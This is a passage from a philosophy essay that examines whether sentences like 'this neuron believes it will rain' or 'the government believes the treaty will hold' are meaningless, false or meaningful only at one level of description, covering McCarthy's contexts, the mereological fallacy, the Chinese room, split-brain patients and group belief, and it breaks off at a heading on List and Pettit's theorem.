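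It fits them because of these rules about presupposition, not merely because it leaves some sentences without a truth value. In weak Kleene logic, a sentence has no truth value if any part of it has none, which wrongly makes the sentence with "if" defective. In strong Kleene logic, a sentence with "or" is true if either half is true, so "Either this neuron believes it will rain or it is firing" is true when the neuron is firing, and its oddness is unexplained. A *supervaluation* assigns the defective part each truth value in turn and counts the whole as true if it comes out true both times. This has the same problem with the sentence about firing, but it makes "Either this neuron believes it will rain or it does not" true, whereas both Kleene logics leave that sentence without a truth value.

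James Shaw offered independent evidence that some sentences have no truth value. Suppose Bob's yard contains trees and a pile of planks. In "Bob uprooted everything in his yard and burned it", we take "everything" to cover only the trees. Shaw explained this by saying that "Bob uprooted a plank" has no truth value, and that we choose an interpretation that gives the whole sentence one. But Poppy Mankowitz described a man who untangles the cables on his desk, puts them away and leaves the books. "He untangled and put away everything on his desk" is false, so "everything" still covers the books, even though nobody can untangle a book.

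### A plain falsehood

The simplest diagnosis is that neurons have no beliefs, so the scientist said something false. The negation is then true, and so is the sentence with "if", provided that we count a conditional as true when its first half is false, as logicians do. The sentence with "or" is true if the neuron is firing and false otherwise.

Falsehood alone does not explain the oddness. "2 + 2 = 5" is obviously false, but nobody is tempted to call it meaningless. The negation might be odd because it is too obvious to be worth saying, but that would not explain why the sentence with "or" is odd too. That sentence is neither obviously true nor obviously false, since its truth depends on whether the neuron is firing.

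Magidor therefore combined falsehood with a failed presupposition. On her view, the sentence about the neuron is false, and it sounds odd because speakers do not take it for granted that neurons have beliefs. A true sentence can sound odd for the same reason. Magidor (2016), in *Response to Abrusán, Shaw, and Elbourne*, suggested that "Space-time is curved" would have sounded like a category mistake before the theory of relativity, though it was already true. She also noted that the oddness comes in degrees. "This rock is thinking about the theory of relativity" is not as bad as the same sentence about a number, because it is easier to go along with a rock that thinks. By the same reasoning, "this government believes" is not odd, because hardly anyone objects to governments having beliefs.

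Her argument against missing truth values comes from Timothy Williamson. It uses the principles that a statement is true if and only if things are as it states, and false if and only if they are not. Suppose "This neuron believes it will rain" is neither true nor false. Since it is not true, the neuron does not believe it will rain. Since it is not false, it is not the case that the neuron does not believe it will rain, which contradicts the first conclusion.

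Shaw replied that the principles seem compelling only for ordinary sentences, and that "It is true that the number two is green if and only if the number two is green" sounds as bad as its parts. Magidor answered that a true sentence can sound bad when its presupposition fails. Reviewing her book *Category Mistakes* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews in 2014, Manuel García-Carpintero accepted that category mistakes are failed presuppositions but not that they are false. He argued that we can take "Mallory reached the summit of Everest" as an attempt to describe the world even if we can never check it, but he saw no possible way of finding out whether "two is green" is true except by stipulation. Magidor answered this kind of worry in an interview with Richard Marshall, also titled *Category Mistakes*. She argued that if God told you that "two is green" has a truth value and made you bet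 on which, you would choose "false". This assumes that the sentence has a truth value, which is the point in dispute.

Magidor has a better case with the neuron than with the number two. We know what it is for a person to believe something, and a single neuron lacks almost everything that leads us to ascribe beliefs to people. We therefore have a reason to call the sentence about the neuron false, rather than merely stipulating that it is.

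### Two senses, or two standpoints

Perhaps "believes" has a second sense for cells, in which a neuron believes it will rain when its firing carries information about coming rain. The scientist's sentence could then be true in this sense and false in the ordinary one, and the truth of its negation would also depend on the sense. If so, "Anna believes it will rain, and so does this neuron" should sound like a pun, and it does. But "The minister believed the treaty would hold, and so did the government" sounds normal, so an ambiguity is more plausible for neurons than for governments.

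This test is not conclusive, because some words seem to allow two senses at once. In "Lunch, which took place on Tuesday, was delicious", an event took place on Tuesday and the food was delicious. David Liebesman and Magidor explain such sentences without a second sense, by holding that things can have the same property in different ways. For example, a novel can be on a shelf because a copy of it is there. Similarly, a government could have the same property that a minister has when he believes something, but have it through its ministers and their papers. "Believes" could then have the same meaning for both in a single sentence, though we would still need to know which ministers and papers are enough for the government to believe something.

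On a relative-truth account, a sentence has one meaning, but its truth value can vary with who assesses it. John MacFarlane, who developed this idea in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), applied it to statements like "this is tasty", which may be true as assessed by one person and false as assessed by another. Similarly, a scientist who models neurons as small predictors might assess the sentence about the neuron as true while a colleague assesses it as false. Within any one standpoint, "not", "if" and "or" work as usual. The sentence about Anna needs a standpoint that covers both beliefs and firing. But this account does not explain the oddness, since for the colleague the sentence is merely false.

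### Meaning relative to a level

"Neuron" belongs to a description of cells and "believes" to a description of people. "This neuron believes it will rain" uses both vocabularies, so it belongs to neither description, and on the strict view it has no truth conditions at either level. It is therefore not relatively meaningful, because a relatively meaningful sentence must have truth conditions at some level. The strict view gives the same result for "Anna believes it will rain because this neuron is firing", which also uses both vocabularies but is an ordinary sentence rather than an odd one.

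We could add a joint language for cells and people. If it lets us apply "believes" to neurons, the scientist's sentence has truth conditions. If it has a rule that only people believe things, it brings back Ryle's categories, and Magidor objects to such rules. A mathematician might say that polynomials, like numbers, can be prime or composite, and then call a particular polynomial prime. This doesn't sound odd, though a polynomial is still not a number. Similarly, someone could say, "Not only people but also neurons have beliefs. This one, for example, believes it will rain." That is surprising and probably false, but we can discuss it.

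The table shows the results, assuming that the neuron is firing, that neurons have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, and that a conditional is true when its first half is false.

| Diagnosis | Negation | "If" | "Or" | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How the sentence sounds* | *Odd* | *Acceptable* | *Odd* | *Acceptable* |
| Category mistake, meaningless | Meaningless | Meaningless | Meaningless | True or false |
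| Failed presupposition, no truth value | No truth value | True | No truth value | True or false |
| Plain falsehood | True | True | True | True or false |
| Falsehood with a failed presupposition (Magidor) | True but odd | True | True but odd | True or false |
| Ambiguity of "believes" | Depends on the sense | True in both senses | True in both senses | True or false in the sense for people |
| Relative truth | Depends on the standpoint | True from both scientists' standpoints | True from any standpoint that covers firing | True or false from a standpoint that covers both levels |
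| Meaning relative to a level | No truth conditions | No truth conditions | No truth conditions | No truth conditions |

Only the two diagnoses that involve presupposition match how all four sentences sound, so the neuron case does not require a separate notion of meaning.

### Missing designata and points of view

McCarthy (1969), in *Semantics of Natural Language*, wanted to explain which circumstances make a sentence true and what its phrases designate. He allowed a well-formed sentence or phrase to have no designatum (nothing that it stands for) in some or all circumstances. His examples were "This sentence is false", "Pegasus", and "John's son" if John has no son.

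McCarthy gave two reasons why grammatical rules cannot screen out such expressions. First, whether a sentence is meaningful may depend on the circumstances, and the grammar of "John's son" does not change when John has a child. Second, even in mathematics, where circumstances do not matter, there may be no mechanical rule that excludes every sentence that seems meaningless without also excluding some that seem meaningful. Magidor also starts from the dependence on circumstances, but concludes that the sentence is meaningful in all of them. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because McCarthy, as he noted, had not yet distinguished an expression's sense from its denotation, the thing it stands for.

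McCarthy (1970), in *Notes for Semantics Position Paper*, distinguished meaning from denotation. He defined semantics as the study of a function, denotation(expression, situation), and gave two expressions the same meaning if they have the same denotation in every situation. "John's son" then has a meaning even when John is childless, although it has no denotation in that situation. This is closer to Strawson's diagnosis than to Ryle's. But the definition doesn't distinguish between the meanings of sentences that never have a denotation. "This neuron believes it will rain" and "The number two is green" may both be of this kind, yet no translator would confuse them.

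By 1980 McCarthy wanted the denotation to depend on a point of view as well. He took the idea from the logician Dana Scott's *Advice on Modal Logic* (1970). In modal logic, the study of necessity and possibility, we evaluate a sentence at an *index*, such as a possible world. A sentence is necessary at one index if it is true at every index related to the first in a certain way. McCarthy proposed treating points of view as indices, so that a theory of governments could be one index and a theory of officials another.

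Against Scott's advice, McCarthy also wanted to write the indices into ordinary first-order logic, where we can name them and generalise about them. He had done something similar in 1969, when he wrote "The book is on the table" as on(Book, Table, Situation). To connect the indices, he introduced a relation corr(x1, x2, i1, i2), which holds when entity x1 at index i1 corresponds to entity x2 at index i2. x1 and x2 have to be concepts or names of names, because an entity at one index may be missing from another. He was mainly interested in entities that are meaningful at only a few indices, and he thought the relation might have to cover predicates and functions too. He expected difficulty with people's beliefs about points of view, such as a diplomat's belief that her colleagues see the other country as a single actor.

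The notes do not contain a finished system, but we can use the notation Ist(c, p) from McCarthy's 2000 paper, which means that p is true in context c. Let G be the theory of governments, O the theory of officials, and B the sentence "the government believes the treaty will hold". If B is relatively meaningful, then:

Ist(G, B) ∨ Ist(G, Not B)

¬Ist(O, B) ∧ ¬Ist(O, Not B)

In words, B is true or false in G and neither in O. We do not need a third truth value, because we use the usual logic to talk about G and O. Williamson's contradiction does not arise, since "B is not true in O" is a different claim from "Not B is true in O". But the second formula also holds if B is in O's vocabulary and O does not determine whether it is true, as happens for some movements in the theory of skiing. To express that B lacks meaning in O, we have to add that B is not in O's vocabulary.

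### What the notion explains, and what it costs

The treaty sentence is a better case for relative meaning than the neuron sentence. It doesn't sound odd, and everyone grants that governments have beliefs, so no presupposition fails. If the ministers' opinions don't settle whether the government believes the treaty will hold, they give us no more reason to accept the sentence's negation than to accept the sentence. The speaker also need not have one of several senses in mind.

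A supervaluation can handle much of this without a new notion of meaning. With three ministers, we can treat the majority rule, the prime minister rule and the unanimity rule as equally acceptable, and count "the government believes it" as true or false only where all three rules agree. The sentence is then true in one of the eight states, false in three, and neither in the other four. This accounts for both the clear cases and the mixed ones, and "either the government believes it or it does not" is true in all eight.

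A supervaluation does not explain how a diplomat who uses none of these rules can get a definite answer in one of the four unsettled states. Relative truth and relative meaning both explain it, because she gets the answer from her theory of governments. They differ about someone who uses only the description of officials. Under relative truth, that description would have to count as a standpoint from which the sentence has a truth value. Under relative meaning, the sentence can have no truth value, which is more accurate if the description has no rule for applying the word "believes" to a government. This advantage is clearest for "the government could have left the treaty", where we may not know what to hold fixed even with a complete record of the officials. Relative meaning loses the advantage if people have agreed on a rule for working out a government's beliefs.

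The price is that familiar inferences no longer work across levels. Let R be "the minister resigned". If B is true in G and R is true in O, we cannot infer that "B and R" is true in either, because neither theory contains both sentences. Nor can we get from B to R by way of "if the government believed the treaty would hold, the minister resigned", until we restate that conditional as a rule about the two theories:

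Ist(G, B) → Ist(O, R)

McCarthy called rules that carry conclusions between contexts *lifting rules*. They show how ordinary speech can mix levels, but they also weaken the claim that B has no meaning outside G. Ist(G, B) has a definite truth value in the language we use to state the rule, so anyone who speaks that language can express what B means by adding "according to the theory of governments".

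Even contraposition requires two extra assumptions. From "if all the ministers are dead, the government does not believe the treaty will hold" and "the government believes the treaty will hold", we naturally infer that not all the ministers are dead. Let D be "all the ministers are dead". The conditional becomes Ist(O, D) → Ist(G, Not B), and we are given Ist(G, B). If we assume that G is consistent, we can rule out Ist(G, Not B), so D is not true in O. To conclude that Not D is true in O, we must also assume that either D or Not D is true in O.

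An approximate theory may be inconsistent. In the 2000 paper, McCarthy allowed that the conditions for asserting and for denying that one block is on another might both hold, which would make the simple theory of blocks inconsistent. He added that the contradiction cannot spread to the rest of our reasoning without strong lifting rules. The same could happen if one rule lets us assert that a government believes the treaty will hold when its orders assume so, and another lets us deny that it believes this when most of its ministers expect a breach. Lifting rules could then carry the contradiction from the government to a minister. If they let us infer from the government's belief that a minister signed an order, and from its lack of that belief that he did not, we get a contradiction about the minister too.

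## People, brains and the parts of a system

A government and its ministers can both have beliefs, so a theory of governments and a theory of officials at least share the word "believes". It is less clear that a theory of people and a theory of brains share it. When Anna sees dark clouds and expects rain, the belief may be hers alone, or some part of her brain may also have it, or have something simpler of the same kind.

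### Personal and sub-personal explanation

A man touches a hot stove and pulls his hand away. If we ask why, he answers that it hurt. If we ask how he knew it hurt, he has nothing to add, because people do not infer that they are in pain from anything else. A physiologist can still trace signals from his skin to his spinal cord and brain, and back to the muscles of his arm. In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Dennett called the man's kind of explanation *personal* and the physiologist's *sub-personal*. He accepted that certain nerve activity accompanies pain, but held that the physiologist is no longer explaining pain.

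Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, defended the distinction in this early form. On her reading, Dennett thought that mental entities belong only in non-mechanistic explanations, and that it makes no sense to identify them with brain states, which belong in mechanistic ones. He compared them to a voice, which a singer can lose even though it is not one of the parts of her throat.

This is a claim about meaning, and it comes close to treating "he is in pain" as relatively meaningful. But the argument for it shows only that the physiologist can explain what happens without the word "pain". It doesn't show that the sentence lacks truth conditions in terms of nerves. If the man's nerves determine whether he is in pain, a defender of supervenience can still give those conditions by listing all the states of his nerves in which he is in pain.

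Psychologists also use "sub-personal" for explanations that apply mental terms to parts of a person instead of the whole person. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of working memory, which psychologists divide into three components. One stores and rehearses speech-like sounds, another handles images and movement in space, and a "central executive" coordinates these two and discriminates between relevant and irrelevant information. Rehearsing and discriminating are things people do, but psychologists here ascribe them to components of working memory.

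### The mereological fallacy

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker objected to ascribing psychological states to the brain instead of the person. The psychologist Chris Frith later made a typical claim of this kind when he remarked that the brain uses a rule to decide whether an object is concave or convex. Bennett and Hacker called the error the *mereological fallacy*, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. They charged neuroscientists, in Schaal's summary (*Naming Our Concerns about Neuroscience*, 2005), with ascribing to the brain concepts that only make sense when ascribed to whole animals.

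The argument comes from Wittgenstein. We learn to use "sees", "believes" and "is in pain" of creatures that look, answer and wince, and this behaviour is part of what gives the words their meaning. The connection is not an entailment, as Hacker stressed in *‘Only of a Human Being and What Behaves like a Human Being …’* (2024), so a person can be in pain and hide it. But a brain can't wince or suppress a wince. Bennett and Hacker concluded that a brain neither sees nor is blind, and by the same reasoning Frith's brain neither decides nor fails to decide. Their complaint is therefore about meaning. In a 2014 abstract that SysCoI's *The Mereological Fallacy* (2026) reprints, Harry Smit and Hacker acknowledged that this kind of incoherence is not strictly a fallacy, since a fallacy is an invalid argument.

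Bennett and Hacker also offered a history of the error. According to a review of *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they argued that the first two generations of modern brain scientists kept Descartes's division between mind and body. The third generation rejected his immaterial mind but kept the structure of his explanations, so that seeing, which he had attributed to a mind inside the person, was now attributed to the brain.

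Bennett and Hacker agree that a leg may hurt and a head may itch, so they cannot say that mental words never apply to parts, and they have to make their case one word at a time. The arguments that category mistakes are meaningful also count against the strong charge that ascribing beliefs or decisions to a brain is senseless. The weaker charge that such an ascription is useless is often right. If we ask how Anna tells a hollow from a bump, and the answer is that her brain decides which it is, we still have to ask how her brain tells them apart.

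### Simpler versions in the parts

By the time Dennett answered Bennett and Hacker in 2007, he was applying the intentional stance to parts of the brain as well as to people. His way of making such ascriptions useful, as Balderas Rosas (2014) described it in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, was to ascribe increasingly simple psychological states to the parts.

Suppose Anna looks at a photograph of a dent in a car door. One group of cells in her brain responds to the brightness at each point, a second compares the top of the dented patch with the bottom, and a third combines the result with a built-in assumption that light comes from above. The third group "takes" the patch to be hollow because its top is darker. It does not know what a car is, and the first group does not make comparisons. Explaining Anna's perception this way would be circular only if some part needed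 all the abilities being explained. Each part has fewer abilities than that, and at the lowest level a cell either fires or does not.

Dennett therefore asks whether the ascription is useful, and he holds that a sufficiently useful one is also true because it picks out a real pattern. He accused Bennett and Hacker of declaring what makes sense without studying how people talk. Hacker could reply that "takes the patch to be hollow" has a new sense when the subject is a group of cells, so Dennett has changed the topic, much as his physiologist did.

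Dennett's reply leaves a further difficulty with the simplest parts. We could equally say that the third group believes that the patch is hollow, that its top is darker, or that the light there is uneven. The group does so little that we have no reason to choose one of these beliefs over the others, just as a very short cryptogram has many solutions. "Detects" and "compares" are safer words for such a part than "believes".

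### Figdor's literal reading

Scientists already go further than Dennett's cautious "sort of". Smortchkova's *Pieces of Mind*, a review of the philosopher Carrie Figdor's 2018 book of the same name, quotes journal articles that ascribe awareness to the tip of a plant's root and a representation of confidence to neurons in the parietal cortex. Figdor's *Literalism* holds that scientists mean such words literally, and that the words refer to the same capacities as when we speak of people. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Pieces of Mind* explains that this claim is only about meaning, so "neurons predict" may be false even though "predict" stands for the same kind of activity in a neuron, a pea plant, a dog and a child.

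Part of her case is that scientists use the same mathematical models for very different organisms. In the drift-diffusion model of decisions, evidence for one of two options builds up at an average rate v, with random fluctuations of size s. The subject chooses when the total reaches either of two limits, which are separated by a distance a. If the total starts halfway between the limits, the chance of reaching the correct one is 1/(1 + e^(−va/s²)). When va/s² is 2, for example, the subject is right 88 per cent of the time. Psychologists developed the model for human choices, and biologists have since fitted it to fruit flies choosing between smells.

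To say that a fly decides, we need some reason, beyond the shared formula, to regard the quantity that builds up as evidence and the limits as options. The same mathematics describes a speck of dust drifting through a liquid between two walls, and nobody thinks the speck decides which wall to touch.

Figdor gives a better answer to Bennett and Hacker in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*. She points out that even if people learn about minds from the human case, it does not follow that human beings set the standard for correct ascriptions. She notes that we already accept this point for perception. Ordinary speech also applies psychological words to whales, birds and apes, as García Rodríguez (2020) observes in *Cognition beyond the human domain*.

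In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor says the strongest competitor to Literalism is the view that scientists use these words literally but with a different, technical reference. She asks its defenders for a principled way to distinguish the technical uses from the ordinary ones without assuming the answer. Both accounts count against the strict view of levels, because on either one a neuroscientist can test "this neuron predicts a reward" by recording from the neuron. This does not extend to "this neuron believes it will rain", because no such recording would support that sentence.

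### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined a man who reads English but no Chinese, locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. The batches serve as background knowledge, a story and questions about the story. He follows English instructions for matching symbols between batches and choosing which symbols to hand back. He can identify the symbols only by their shapes. With good enough instructions, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that no computer understands Chinese merely by running a program, since the man does everything such a computer does.

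According to the systems reply, the man does not understand Chinese, but he is only part of a system that does. In the version of Searle's answer given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the man memorises the rules and the script and performs every operation in his head, but still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that the system does not understand it either, because the system is now just a part of him.

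Let U(x) mean that x understands Chinese. Call the man m, the man together with his papers w, and the process he carries out from memory r. Searle's two arguments then run in opposite directions:

- Before he memorises the rules: ¬U(m), and m is part of w, so ¬U(w).
- After he memorises them: ¬U(m), and r is part of m, so ¬U(r).

The first argument carries a denial from a part to the whole, which fails in general, since no single neuron of a Chinese speaker understands Chinese. The second carries a denial from the whole to a part, and it is valid only if we add the following premise:

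∀x ∀y ((Part(x, y) ∧ U(x)) → U(y))

The principle is that if any part of a thing understands Chinese, the thing itself does. Searle relied on it when he inferred that nothing in the man understands Chinese because the man himself does not.

The premise looks plausible because a Chinese speaker's language areas are connected to the rest of her. She can act on what she reads in Chinese or report it in English. The man, by contrast, can correctly answer in Chinese whether a customer in the story ate his hamburger, yet be unable to say in English whether the story has a customer in it. McCarthy accused Searle of confusing the mental qualities of one process with those of another that it is interpreting. Programmers deal with such pairs every day. An *interpreter* is a program that carries out another program's instructions one at a time, and it can run a banking program without containing any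 rule about interest.

Searle also had an argument that does not depend on the premise about parts. In a letter Dennett quoted in The New York Review of Books, Searle wrote that the bits of paper add nothing to the neurophysiological powers of the man's brain. Dennett replied that this misunderstood the systems reply, since nobody claims that the larger system gives the man himself any special power. But Searle held that understanding is a product of the causal features of brains. If so, the process r fails to understand because it lacks the right causal features, whatever the man understands. The thought experiment then adds little support, because someone who doubts the causal claim will also doubt what Searle says about r.

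Rejecting the premise about parts doesn't settle whether r understands anything. The parties agree well enough on what "understands Chinese" means to disagree about whether it is true of r, so their dispute is about truth. To keep the man's ignorance from counting against the system, we only have to say which of the two we are talking about, and we don't need relative meaning to do that.

### Counting believers in a split brain

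Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each hemisphere receives what the eyes see on the opposite side and mainly controls the opposite hand, and the left hemisphere usually controls speech. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) report in *Split-Brain* that when researchers flashed the word "Texas" to the left of a patient's gaze, the patient, Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand but could not say why. His drawing suggests that he knew which word had appeared, although his speech suggests that he did not. We could ascribe the knowledge to one of two believers in his head, or to a single believer who cannot report everything he knows.

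Researchers usually ask how many conscious agents there are in a split-brain patient, which is not quite the same as asking how many believers there are. For decades the textbook answer was two conscious agents. Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) challenged it in *Split brain* with two patients, DDC and DDV, whose scans confirmed that surgeons had completely cut the corpus callosum. The British Psychological Society counted five experiments in the study. Dots, shapes or pictures appeared on one side of a screen or on both, and the patients detected, located, matched or named them, answering with the left hand, with the right hand or aloud.

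If each hemisphere were a separate agent, the left hand should do well only with objects on the left, and the right hand and speech only with objects on the right. Pinto and colleagues found that performance was well above chance throughout. It varied with the side on which an object appeared but not with how the patient answered, even in trials where the patient was confident. But the patients could not tell whether two objects on opposite sides were the same. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

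Neuroskeptic's *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness?* quotes a passage from the study in which both patients reported that they saw their whole visual field and that their conscious unity had not changed since the operation. These reports are weak evidence, because a speaking hemisphere that knew nothing of a second perceiver would say the same.

Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, offered three other explanations. Each hemisphere may guide the hand on its own side well enough to point. Crude information about location may pass through deep brain connections that the surgeons left intact. Or one hemisphere may signal to the other through tiny movements of the eyes or face, called *cross-cueing*. They also interpreted the results differently, taking them to show that the patient could report where an object was, but not what it was, using the hand or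 voice controlled by the "wrong" hemisphere, as one would expect from cross-cueing.

Older experiments supported them. Two patients could name which of two numbers had appeared on the left, but took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer than for numbers on the right. One of them, LB, could also name any digit from 2 to 9, and took steadily longer for larger ones. He admitted to counting silently until a number "stood out". Another patient, JW, saw "hot" with one hemisphere and "dog" with the other. His left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog, so both words guided the drawing without being combined into one meaning. Volz and colleagues criticised the 2017 study for not reporting response times for most of its spoken answers, because those times might have revealed a delay like LB's.

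Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, replied that patients don't need to develop elaborate cues, since in daily life they can show everything to both hemispheres by moving their eyes. They also thought cues could probably carry no more than one bit, enough to distinguish two possibilities. Distinguishing LB's eight digits required three bits, though it is unknown whether muscular cues or connections inside the brain carried them. Pinto and colleagues dismissed the possibility that a hemisphere controlled the hand on its own side, which de Haan and colleagues had left unsettled.

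The 2023 paper reported two new experiments with DDC. In the first, two shapes appeared for 0.12 seconds, and he said aloud whether they were the same and how sure he was. He did three blocks of 48 trials, with both shapes on one side in half of the trials and one shape on each side in the rest. DDC did better than chance only when the shapes were on the same side. Yet he was highly confident in 52 per cent of the trials across the two sides, against 21 per cent of those within one side, and he remarked that comparing shapes across the two sides felt much easier.

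In the second experiment, a square or a circle appeared on one side. After a pause, a question mark or an X appeared on the same side or the other. DDC had to choose the first shape if he saw a question mark, and an X if he saw an X. He could combine the two displays even when they reached different hemispheres, and Pinto and colleagues inferred that slow, deliberate thinking remains unified. But this required only one bit to pass from one hemisphere to the other, identifying either the shape or the sign. Pinto and colleagues thought a cue could carry one bit, and the pause gave DDC time to send it.

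Volz and colleagues also had positive evidence for two streams of consciousness. In a 1994 experiment, split-brain patients found a target roughly twice as fast when the researchers divided the display between the two sides, while people with intact brains were no faster. But a system with a single believer can run two searches at once, just as a person can breathe and read at the same time. Patients also differ from one another. Johnson (1980) found that one patient, LB, could name two things shown on opposite sides but could not say whether they were the same, while another, NG, could match such pairs but could not name the one on the left.

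In a 2020 review, de Haan and colleagues from both camps, including Pinto, Volz and Hillyard, judged the evidence insufficient to decide between one agent and two. They proposed asking each hemisphere to choose freely among four options and to indicate its choice by imagining something that a brain scanner could detect. Two independent agents choosing at random would agree only a quarter of the time. But two hemispheres with the same memories and habits might well share favourites, so frequent agreement would not prove there was one agent.

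McCarthy's criteria do not settle Joe's case either. Consistency favours two believers, because we then need not say that Joe both knew and did not know the word. Economy favours one, because the hemispheres share a childhood, a home and nearly all their opinions, and we would have to list these twice for two believers. In any case, we can apply the criteria only after deciding whether the machine is Joe or one of his hemispheres. As with the two accounts of the electric blanket, choosing a level of description does not decide that.

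De Haan and colleagues mentioned philosophers' suggestions that a split brain contains two agents who share some of their experiences, or a number of agents that is not whole. They also thought the hemispheres might communicate badly soon after the operation and learn to coordinate later, in which case the best count could change over the years. Some ascriptions do not depend on the number of agents. Split-brain patients can report a flash anywhere in their visual field, so "Joe knew that something had appeared" may be true however many agents we count, but the truth of "Joe knew that the word was 'Texas'" depends on whether we ascribe to Joe everything that either hemisphere knows.

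## Nations, committees and networks of processors

The difficulty with Joe was counting the believers in one head. With nations, everyone agrees that the citizens have beliefs, and the dispute is about whether the nation has any besides theirs.

### A nation's disapproval

In his notes of March 1980, McCarthy took as an example the sentence "The U.S. disapproves of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan". He accepted that this disapproval corresponds to that of many individual Americans, but he considered it a distinct entity. Some theories of international behaviour use the opinions of nations to draw conclusions, without needing a list of the people or office-holders whose disapproval constitutes each nation's.

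For example, someone in Kabul might have reasoned that the United States disapproved of the Soviet invasion, that countries often restrict trade with states whose conduct they condemn, and that American grain shipments to the Soviet Union might therefore fall. President Carter did restrict them in January 1980. This reasoning doesn't refer to any individual American. To restate its first step in terms of Americans, we would have to decide whether the president's opinion is enough, whether the Senate's counts, and whether it matters if most voters have never thought about Afghanistan. The person in Kabul can reach the conclusion without deciding any of this. But this doesn't establish relative meaning in the strict sense, because a catalogue might still exist even if nobody needs it.

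McCarthy did not think that ascribing an attitude to a nation justifies treating it as a person in every respect, and he observed that common sense doesn't go that far either. We ascribe goals, beliefs and actions to nations, and we suppose that they do some things because they believe these will serve their goals, but we don't infer that they sleep. He thought it would be interesting to formalise how far the ascription can go, but did not attempt it. His seven criteria give part of the answer. They require fairly consistent beliefs, goals, and actions that fit both, and a nation can meet them without having other human abilities such as sleep.

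He also suspected that ascribing attitudes to nations may stop being useful once someone needs a concrete analysis. Such an ascription might be the best way for an Afghan who knows no American by name to express what he knows, but it would not suit anyone better informed. An American policy analyst might have no reason to say that the United States is angry at the Soviet Union, but might still say that Afghans believe it is.

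The analyst is a problem for the strict view. She describes her own country in terms of departments and officials, but to ascribe this belief to Afghans and predict what they will do as a result, she has to understand the sentence "the United States is angry". She finds the sentence too crude to be worth asserting, but it still has meaning for her. Someone with an accurate thermometer can likewise understand "it's warm in here" and prefer to give the temperature.

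Everyday talk mixes levels because, as McCarthy put it, the attitudes of nations "interact" with those of individuals and groups at the next level of analysis. An Iowa farmer, for example, could share his country's disapproval of the invasion but resent the restrictions on grain. To say that he shares it, we need to describe him and the country in the same vocabulary. This requires a theory that covers both nations and individuals, or one that covers only individuals but includes a rule for working out a country's attitudes from those of its people.

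### Adding up the members

The philosopher Anthony Quinton proposed the simplest rule in his 1970s essay *Social Objects*, which is that ascribing a mental state to a group indirectly ascribes it to the members. On this view, to say that the working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most workers are determined to resist it. Accounts are *summative* if they treat a group's belief as consisting in most of its members holding that belief, as Quinton's does, and *non-summative* if they don't.

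A summative account, which ascribes beliefs to a group based only on what its members think, suits groups with no organisation. To say that the passengers on a delayed train believe it will be cancelled is just to say that most of them believe it. The account suits committees less well. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert imagined a college whose library committee and food committee happen to have the same members, all of whom think that the college meals contain too much starch. The food committee may have discussed the matter and reached that view, while the library committee has no view about starch. A summative account gives both committees the same beliefs because they have the same members.

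In *On Social Facts* (1989), Gilbert proposed instead that a group believes something when its members are *jointly committed* to believing it as a body. Once every member has openly expressed readiness to be committed together with the others, and this is common knowledge among them, the commitment binds them all, and no member can cancel it alone. It requires them to speak and act, as far as possible, as parts of a single believer, whether or not each of them personally holds the belief. If a member of the food committee tells the kitchen that the meals are fine, her colleagues are entitled to rebuke her, unless she explains that she is speaking for herself. The library committee has no belief about starch because nobody has made such a commitment as one of its members.

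K. Brad Wray objected in 2001 that this describes *acceptance*, not belief. A committee can adopt the view that the meals are starchy because it has to finish a report, but a person cannot come to believe it because it would be convenient. Gilbert's defenders can answer that group beliefs need not resemble personal beliefs in this respect. On McCarthy's test, the ascription is legitimate if it gives the same information about the committee as it would about a person. If the committee defends its view, acts on it and would revise it if the menus changed, then "the committee believes" conveys much of what it would convey about a person. It conveys less if the members forget the view after sending the report.

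Gilbert's account is also hard to apply to a whole nation. Most Americans never expressed to one another any readiness to disapprove, as a body, of the invasion. One could reply that they are jointly committed to letting their government speak for them, but many citizens have done nothing that resembles this.

### The discursive dilemma

Many committees vote rather than informally adding up opinions or negotiating a joint position. Suppose three members of a committee consider two propositions about the other party to a treaty. Let p be "they want to keep the treaty" and q be "they are able to keep it".

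| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars had already found it in courts. Suppose three judges must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and he breached it. If their opinions follow the pattern in the table, they find him not liable when they vote directly on liability, but liable when they vote separately on the contract and the breach and then apply the law to the results.

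In a more extreme example, three workers who own their company have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker doubts a different one of these claims, so two of the three accept each claim, but all three oppose the sacrifice. If they have agreed to vote on the three claims and abide by what follows, the company will conclude that it should make the sacrifice, although none of its owners thinks so. If a company's conclusions count as beliefs, no summative account can explain this one.

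Such results may be uncommon. Each of three members can hold any of four consistent sets of opinions about p and q, which gives 64 combinations. The dilemma arises in only six, where one member accepts both propositions, another only p and the third only q. But a group may consider connected questions at different times. List and Pettit imagined a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, a majority may oppose the cuts that the party's earlier votes require. A government could acquire inconsistent beliefs in this way even if every minister's beliefs are consistent.

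### List and Pettit's theorem

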